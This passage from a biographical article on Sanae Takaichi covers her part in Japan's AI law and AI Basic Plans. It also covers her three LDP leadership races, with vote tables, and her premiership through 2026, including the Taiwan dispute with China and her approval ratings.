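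Consent protects employees less than it appears to. An employee whose manager has nominated her for an important project may feel unable to refuse, and if she does refuse, the ministry tells the company. The company then has a legitimate reason to take her off the project, since she cannot see the information. The law forbids the company to punish her for refusing, but it would be hard for her to prove that a later transfer or missed promotion was a punishment. Breaking this rule is also not a crime under the law, because its criminal penalties cover only the leaking and stealing of secrets.

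Reporters could be prosecuted because inciting someone to leak is a crime and their job includes persuading officials to talk. The law therefore treats news-gathering as legitimate if its only aim is to serve the public interest and the reporter neither breaks the law nor uses "extremely unjustifiable means". Prosecutors and judges decide what that phrase means.

### From AI guidelines to an AI law

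Takaichi was also minister of state for science and technology policy, space and intellectual property, according to her profile from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. AI fell under science and technology, but she shared responsibility for it with several colleagues. The communications and economy ministries wrote the guidelines for AI businesses, and Hideki Murai, a deputy chief cabinet secretary, led the government's AI strategy team. Outside advice came from the AI Strategy Council, an expert panel that Kishida's government had set up in May 2023 under Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo.

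Until 2024 Japan relied on existing laws and voluntary guidelines, an approach close to the one Takaichi had proposed to the G7 in 2016. The council began discussing a new law on 22 May 2024, twelve days after the clearance law passed. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024), record that Takaichi opened the meeting by listing that spring's changes: Japan had opened an AI Safety Institute to study how to test AI systems for safety, the European Union had completed its AI Act the day before, and the Council of Europe had adopted a treaty on AI. She then asked the members to discuss a Cabinet Office paper on possible rules, based on a survey of foreign laws and of how well guidelines worked in fields such as finance, transport and medicine.

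She did not say whether she wanted a law. The members broadly supported the paper. One summarised its approach as using voluntary rules as far as possible and considering legal ones for high-risk AI, but pointed out that nobody had yet settled what "high-risk" meant.

The government set up a study group on AI rules that summer, also under Matsuo. It first met on 2 August, jointly with the council, at the prime minister's office. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), Takaichi went a little further than before, saying that Europe and the United States were combining laws with standards and guidelines, and that Japan, which had relied on guidelines, now needed to consider whether to legislate too. She added that in several surveys, many people in Japan and elsewhere had wanted some regulation of AI.

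Kishida closed the meeting by calling it, in effect, the start of the debate on legislation, and he set the terms of that debate. He wanted rules that would reduce risks while promoting innovation, keep up with changes in technology and business, and be compatible with international standards. He also wanted the government itself to buy and use AI properly.

The experts disagreed about how much force the rules should have. One suggested that AI model developers report regularly on how they managed risks, and report serious incidents when they happened. Another had noticed that foreign companies changed the subject when they learned there was no penalty for ignoring Japan's guidelines. A third warned that if Japan's rules were stricter than America's, companies would have no reason to develop AI in Japan.

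Takaichi left the government before the group had settled this. On 1 October 2024 Shigeru Ishiba, who had just beaten her for the LDP presidency, became prime minister, and Kiuchi took over her work on AI and economic security. The group finished its interim report in February 2025. The Cabinet Office's English summary, *Overviews of Interim Report*, gives its main conclusion as "prompt legislation is necessary". The report recommended a stronger central body for AI policy, a national plan, official guidelines, and powers for the government to gather information and advise companies.

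Kiuchi was the responsible minister when Ishiba's government submitted a bill along these lines to the Diet, which passed it on 28 May 2025. The law calls for an AI Strategy Headquarters and an AI Basic Plan. According to a briefing published by the Foreign Press Center Japan (2025), the law's principles include keeping Japan able to develop AI, which it treats as important to national security, and making AI transparent enough for proper use. If AI harms people's rights or interests, the government can investigate and then guide or advise the company responsible, but the law contains no penalties.

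At the council's next meeting, on 2 June, one member called the lack of penalties a weakness that Japan could turn into a strength. According to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), the member argued that regulators with heavy penalties often hesitate to use them in unclear cases, whereas officials who can only investigate and advise may step in earlier. That depends on companies cooperating, and the previous August there had been doubt that foreign developers would. Ishiba set the timetable at the meeting, with the headquarters due by autumn and the plan, including a section on combining AI and robots, due by winter.

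Takaichi therefore played a role in the AI law, but only at its beginning. She was the responsible minister when the Cabinet Office surveyed the options and the government began considering legislation. The minutes do not show her arguing for any particular kind of law, and the experts recommended this one four months after she left the post. She was more involved in how Japan used the law, because she was prime minister when the cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025.

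## Three leadership elections and the premiership

Takaichi ran for the LDP presidency three times, coming third in September 2021, losing a runoff in September 2024 and winning in October 2025. The party's rules affected these results considerably, because ordinary members' votes count for much less in a runoff than in the first round.

### How the LDP elects its president

A candidate must be an LDP member of the Diet and needs nominations from at least 20 colleagues. In the first round, each of the party's Diet members has one vote. Dues-paying party members, who numbered about 916,000 in 2025, also vote, and the party converts their ballots proportionally into as many votes as it has Diet members. In 2025 the LDP had 295 Diet members, so each group had 295 votes. A candidate who gets more than half of the combined total wins outright.

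If no candidate wins a majority in the first round, the top two go straight to a runoff. The Diet members vote again, but the party members do not. Each of the 47 prefectural chapters has one vote, which goes to the finalist who did better among that prefecture's members in the first round. In 2025 this cut the members' share of the total from half to 47 votes out of 342, or about 14%. A finalist who leads in a prefecture by only a few ballots gets its whole vote, and members' ballots for eliminated candidates no longer count.

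When a president resigns mid-term, the party can use a shorter procedure in which only Diet members and three delegates from each prefecture vote. It did so in 2020, when Suga replaced Abe. In 2025 it chose the full procedure, which probably helped Takaichi, since by then she was more popular with party members than with her colleagues in the Diet.

| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 4 | 9 | 5 |
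| First-round votes held by each group | 382 | 368 | 295 |
| Takaichi's votes from Diet members | 114 (30%) | 72 (20%) | 64 (22%) |
| Takaichi's votes from party members | 74 (19%) | 109 (30%) | 119 (40%) |
| Takaichi's first-round total | 188 (third) | 181 (first) | 183 (first) |
| Runoff votes from Diet members | not in runoff | 173 | 149 |
| Runoff votes from prefectural chapters | not in runoff | 21 | 36 |
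| Final result | Kishida beat Taro Kono, 257 to 170 | Lost to Ishiba, 194 to 215 | Beat Koizumi, 185 to 156 |

Takaichi's first-round vote total barely changed across the three leadership elections, but her main support shifted from Diet members to rank-and-file party members.

### 2021: Abe's candidate

Suga announced on 3 September 2021 that he would not seek another term, and Takaichi entered the race five days later. She no longer belonged to a faction, so she depended heavily on Abe, who endorsed her. Keiji Furuya, a veteran conservative, managed her campaign. Her nominators included Kiuchi, who later succeeded her as minister for economic security.

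Takaichi's economic programme continued Abenomics. She wanted to suspend the government's target for balancing its budget until inflation reached 2%, and to spend heavily on protecting the country against crises. She also promised public support for small nuclear reactors and fusion power, and a law to stop sensitive know-how from leaking to China.

Takaichi won 114 votes from Diet members, to 86 for Kono, the minister in charge of vaccinations. But Kono won 169 of the party members' votes to her 74, and she was eliminated. Most of her supporters in the Diet seem to have backed Kishida in the runoff, when his Diet votes rose from 146 to 249.

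### 2024: first place and defeat

By the next contest, Takaichi had lost her patron, Abe, whom a gunman killed in July 2022, and the party's factions were breaking up. In late 2023 it emerged that members of Abe's old faction and another had kept more than 600 million yen of fundraising income off the books. Kishida, whose approval ratings had collapsed, announced in August 2024 that he would not run again, and a record nine candidates entered the race.

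Takaichi had published a book on economic security on 8 July, the second anniversary of Abe's death, and some in the party read it as an early manifesto. Her campaign again promised growth through public spending, without tax rises, and she criticised the Bank of Japan for raising interest rates. She said she would keep visiting Yasukuni as prime minister. She also drew on her work as economic security minister, calling for advanced reactors and fusion to meet growing demand for electricity. Her most powerful ally was Taro Aso, a former prime minister, who led the only faction that had not agreed to disband.

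Takaichi led the first round with 181 votes to 154 for Ishiba, a former defence minister who had run for the leadership four times before. He beat her in the runoff, by 189 votes to 173 among Diet members and 26 to 21 among the prefectures. She would have won if 11 of his supporters in the Diet had voted for her.

### 2025: victory

Under Ishiba, the LDP and its coalition partner, Komeito, lost their majority in the lower house in October 2024 and in the upper house in July 2025. He announced his resignation on 7 September. All five candidates to replace him had run for the leadership before. The favourite was Shinjiro Koizumi, the agriculture minister, whose father, as prime minister, had recruited Takaichi as an "assassin" in 2005.

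Takaichi proposed what she called responsible but proactive public spending. She wanted to scrap a surcharge on petrol and introduce tax breaks for childcare. She also promised that the government would invest with companies in AI, semiconductors, fusion and other strategic technologies. She was more careful about Yasukuni than she had been the year before. According to The Japan Times (2025), she avoided saying whether she would visit the shrine as prime minister.

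Aso backed her again, and many former members of Abe's faction supported her. In the first round she won 183 votes, ahead of Koizumi with 164 and Yoshimasa Hayashi, the chief cabinet secretary, with 134. Kobayashi, her predecessor as economic security minister, and Toshimitsu Motegi, a former party secretary-general, finished far behind. In the runoff she beat Koizumi by 149 votes to 145 among Diet members and by 36 to 11 in the prefectural vote.

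### Why she won the second runoff

Jiji Press' *Takaichi's Win in LDP Race Owed to Aso, Rank-and-File Members* (2025) attributes her victory to Aso and the party's rank-and-file members. The vote counts suggest that the members mattered more. Takaichi's share of Diet members' votes in the runoff rose from 48% in 2024 to 51% in 2025, but she would still have lost by 170 to 171 if the prefectures had split as they did in 2024. With the 2025 prefectural split, she would have beaten Ishiba in 2024 by 209 to 200.

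The prefectural results changed much more than Takaichi's own party-member vote. She won 109 party-member votes in 2024 and 119 in 2025, when fewer were available. Her opponent's vote changed more. Ishiba won 108 in 2024, almost as many as she did, while Koizumi won only 84 in 2025. She therefore owed her victory partly to facing a runoff opponent who was less popular with party members.

The effect of Aso's support is harder to measure. He had also backed her in 2024, when she lost, so his support cannot by itself explain why she won in 2025. But his faction had 43 members, and she would have lost if 15 of her supporters in the Diet had switched to Koizumi. Before the vote, Aso told the faction to back whichever finalist had won more votes from party members in the first round, which polls suggested would be Takaichi. According to Jiji Press, Motegi passed the same message to his former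 faction. This gave the party members' vote influence over Diet members. We don't know how many followed the advice, but Kono, who belonged to Aso's faction, supported Koizumi.

Masato Kamikubo, a political scientist at Ritsumeikan University, told The Japan Times that many Diet members backed Takaichi out of self-interest, hoping she would win back voters from Sanseito, a nationalist party that had gained seats in July. The figures are at least consistent with this. Her vote among Diet members rose by 85 between the rounds, but Kobayashi and Motegi had received only 78 Diet members' votes between them. At least seven of her new supporters must therefore have come from elsewhere, most likely from Hayashi or Koizumi.

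Kamikubo also pointed out that Koizumi and Hayashi had split the moderate vote. Together they had 298 of the 589 valid votes, enough for one candidate to win in the first round. They also had 146 of the party members' votes to Takaichi's 119, which weakens a party official's claim to Jiji Press that the members wanted "a return to conservatism". The split hurt the moderates particularly in the prefectures, because members who had voted for Hayashi could not switch to Koizumi in the runoff. But some of Hayashi's voters might have preferred Takaichi to Koizumi, and the moderates had also been divided in 2024, when Ishiba won.

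Koizumi's campaign suffered from a report that it had asked supporters to post favourable comments about him online. Jiji Press thought this cost him momentum. He still won a larger share of the vote among both lawmakers and party members than in 2024, but there were fewer candidates this time, so the totals don't show how much the affair hurt him.

### From party leader to prime minister

On 4 October Takaichi became the first woman to lead the LDP, but the party was well short of a majority in the Diet. Six days later Komeito, a party with Buddhist roots, ended its 26-year partnership with the LDP. Its leader, Tetsuo Saito, mainly blamed the LDP's response to the funding scandal. Komeito wanted tighter limits on political donations from companies and other organisations, and he considered the LDP's answer inadequate.

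Saito was also uneasy about Takaichi's leadership. Komeito had raised concerns about Yasukuni and about hostility to foreigners, and Takaichi had just given a senior party post to Koichi Hagiuda, a former member of Abe's faction who was involved in the scandal. Takaichi called Komeito's decision to leave one-sided. She told reporters that Saito had told her Komeito would have left no matter who had become LDP president. Even if that is true, appointing Hagiuda made it harder for Komeito to stay.

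Without Komeito, the LDP had 196 of the 465 seats in the lower house, while the three largest opposition parties together had about 210. Those parties could have made one of their leaders prime minister if they had agreed on a candidate. The Diet postponed its vote while both sides negotiated.

Takaichi ended that possibility by winning over one of the three, the Japan Innovation Party, a right-wing party based in Osaka. On 20 October, the LDP and the Japan Innovation Party signed an agreement to pursue an overhaul of social security, a back-up capital region and a smaller lower house. The Japan Innovation Party promised its votes but took no cabinet posts, which made it easier to leave if the LDP did not keep to the agreement.

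The two parties were still two seats short of a majority, so Takaichi needed votes from other lawmakers. On 21 October the lower house elected her with 237 votes, four more than she needed (Michigan Public, 2025). Yoshihiko Noda, leader of the Constitutional Democratic Party, received 149. The upper house also chose her, after a second ballot.

She gave all four of her defeated rivals important jobs. Motegi became foreign minister, Koizumi defence minister and Hayashi communications minister, while Kobayashi took over the Policy Research Council. This helped reunite a party in which nearly half of the Diet members had just voted against her.

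### The first woman in the office

Many people welcomed Takaichi's election as a breakthrough, because Japan has few women in politics and girls could now see a woman in the country's most powerful job. Some feminists were unimpressed. Chizuko Ueno, a prominent sociologist, wrote that the prospect of a first female prime minister did not make her happy. She expected it to raise Japan's place in international rankings of gender equality without making its politics any kinder to women.

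Critics pointed to her opposition to reigning empresses and, above all, to separate surnames for married couples. Japanese law requires a married couple to share a surname, and in about 95% of marriages the wife changes hers. Takaichi prefers to make it easier to use a former name at work.

Her cabinet gave the critics another argument. During the campaign she had said she wanted it to have as many women as Nordic cabinets do, but she appointed only two: Satsuki Katayama, Japan's first female finance minister, and Kimi Onoda, the minister for economic security. Kishida had appointed five women in 2023. Takaichi answered that she valued equality of opportunity above all and had chosen ministers for their abilities.

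That answer would be more convincing if women had an equal chance of becoming candidates for the cabinet. A prime minister has to choose her ministers mostly from her party's Diet members, and few of the LDP's are women. But Takaichi knew this when she made the comparison with the Nordic countries. Her election is good evidence that a woman can reach the top of the LDP, but weaker evidence that the party has become more open to women in general, since her views were close to those of its male conservative leaders.

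### In office

The first crisis of her premiership began on 7 November 2025, a week after a cordial meeting with China's leader, Xi Jinping. An opposition member asked her in the lower house Budget Committee about a conflict over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. She said a Chinese attack on the island could threaten Japan's survival. Under security laws passed in 2015, Japan may respond to such a threat by using force to help a close partner, even if nobody has attacked Japan itself. Earlier prime ministers had generally avoided saying whether a war over Taiwan would qualify.

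China demanded that she retract the remark. Its consul-general in Osaka posted, and later deleted, a message about cutting off a "dirty neck". China also advised its citizens not to travel to Japan, cancelled Japanese cultural events and sent coast guard ships through waters around the disputed Senkaku Islands. In January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they were meant for the military. Takaichi refused to withdraw the remark and maintained that Japan's position had not changed, but she said she would avoid discussing specific scenarios in future. Her supporters could argue that a clear answer helps deter an attack, but it also meant that China could treat an improvised reply as a change of policy.

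The dispute did not hurt her at the polls. She dissolved the lower house on 23 January 2026, and on 8 February the LDP won at least 316 of its 465 seats, the most any party had ever won there. Analysts credited much of the victory to her personal popularity, which was greatest among the young. In one poll, 84% of people in their twenties supported her cabinet. She no longer depended on the Japan Innovation Party in the lower house, where the LDP now had the two-thirds majority needed to override the upper house on most bills. Changing the constitution would also require two-thirds of the upper house and a referendum.

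Takaichi inherited an existing structure for AI policy. MLex's *Japan launches debate on AI Basic Plan under new AI Act* reported that Ishiba had led the first meeting of the AI Strategy Headquarters, which consists of all cabinet ministers and oversees AI policy. Takaichi chaired its meeting on 19 December 2025, which approved the draft of the first AI Basic Plan unchanged. The meeting lasted ten minutes, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, so experts and officials had evidently settled the content beforehand. "AI will dictate our national power," she said, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*. She announced more than 1 trillion yen of investment and told officials to arrange an international summit in Japan on AI's risks and other issues. The plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December, aimed to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop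 and use AI, and to strengthen the AI Safety Institute. By July 2026 the government thought it needed revising. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) concentrates on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves, and on AI built for particular industries. It warns that agents could carry out cyberattacks, threaten jobs and make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. It calls for technical controls and clearer responsibility within organisations, alongside the AI law. Both plans cover risk more than Takaichi's remarks in December, which were mostly about growth.

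Her popularity fell during 2026, though pollsters disagree about how far. A Jiji Press survey in July put support for her cabinet at 49%, its first result below half, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi approval rating dips below 50% for first time*. Yet the business newspaper Nikkei found 62% in September, according to 洪 (2026) in *除安倍第二屆沒人成績這麼好 日經民調：高市早苗內閣支持度連續1年過半*, published by the Taiwanese site Newtalk. One likely reason for the gap is that Nikkei asks undecided people a second time which way they lean. In October the Asahi Shimbun found 50%, down from 68% when she took office. That was still higher than Koizumi's father, Suga, Kishida or Ishiba had at the same stage, according to 洪.

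Cabinet scandals then added to her difficulties. In October she dismissed the agriculture minister, Kazuo Yana, over inappropriate remarks and alleged breaches of election law. In a Kyodo News poll that month, 58% of respondents said she had waited too long to dismiss him, according to *Support for Japan's Takaichi cabinet falls below 50 pct to record low* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. In the same poll, 65% worried about how her plan to cut the tax on food from 8% to 1% for two years would affect public finances. In November she stood by the education minister, Yoshihiro Seki, who had invited government officials to political fundraising events.

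Two polls that month found similar support for her but different levels of opposition. Jiji Press reported 42.8% in favour and 28.5% against in *Takaichi Cabinet Approval Rate Inches Up to 42.8 Pct* (2026). The Mainichi Shimbun's poll of 28 and 29 November found 41% in favour and 45% against, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi Cabinet's disapproval rating hits record high* (2026). Much of the difference comes from people who took neither side, who made up 29% of Jiji's sample but only about 14% of Mainichi's.
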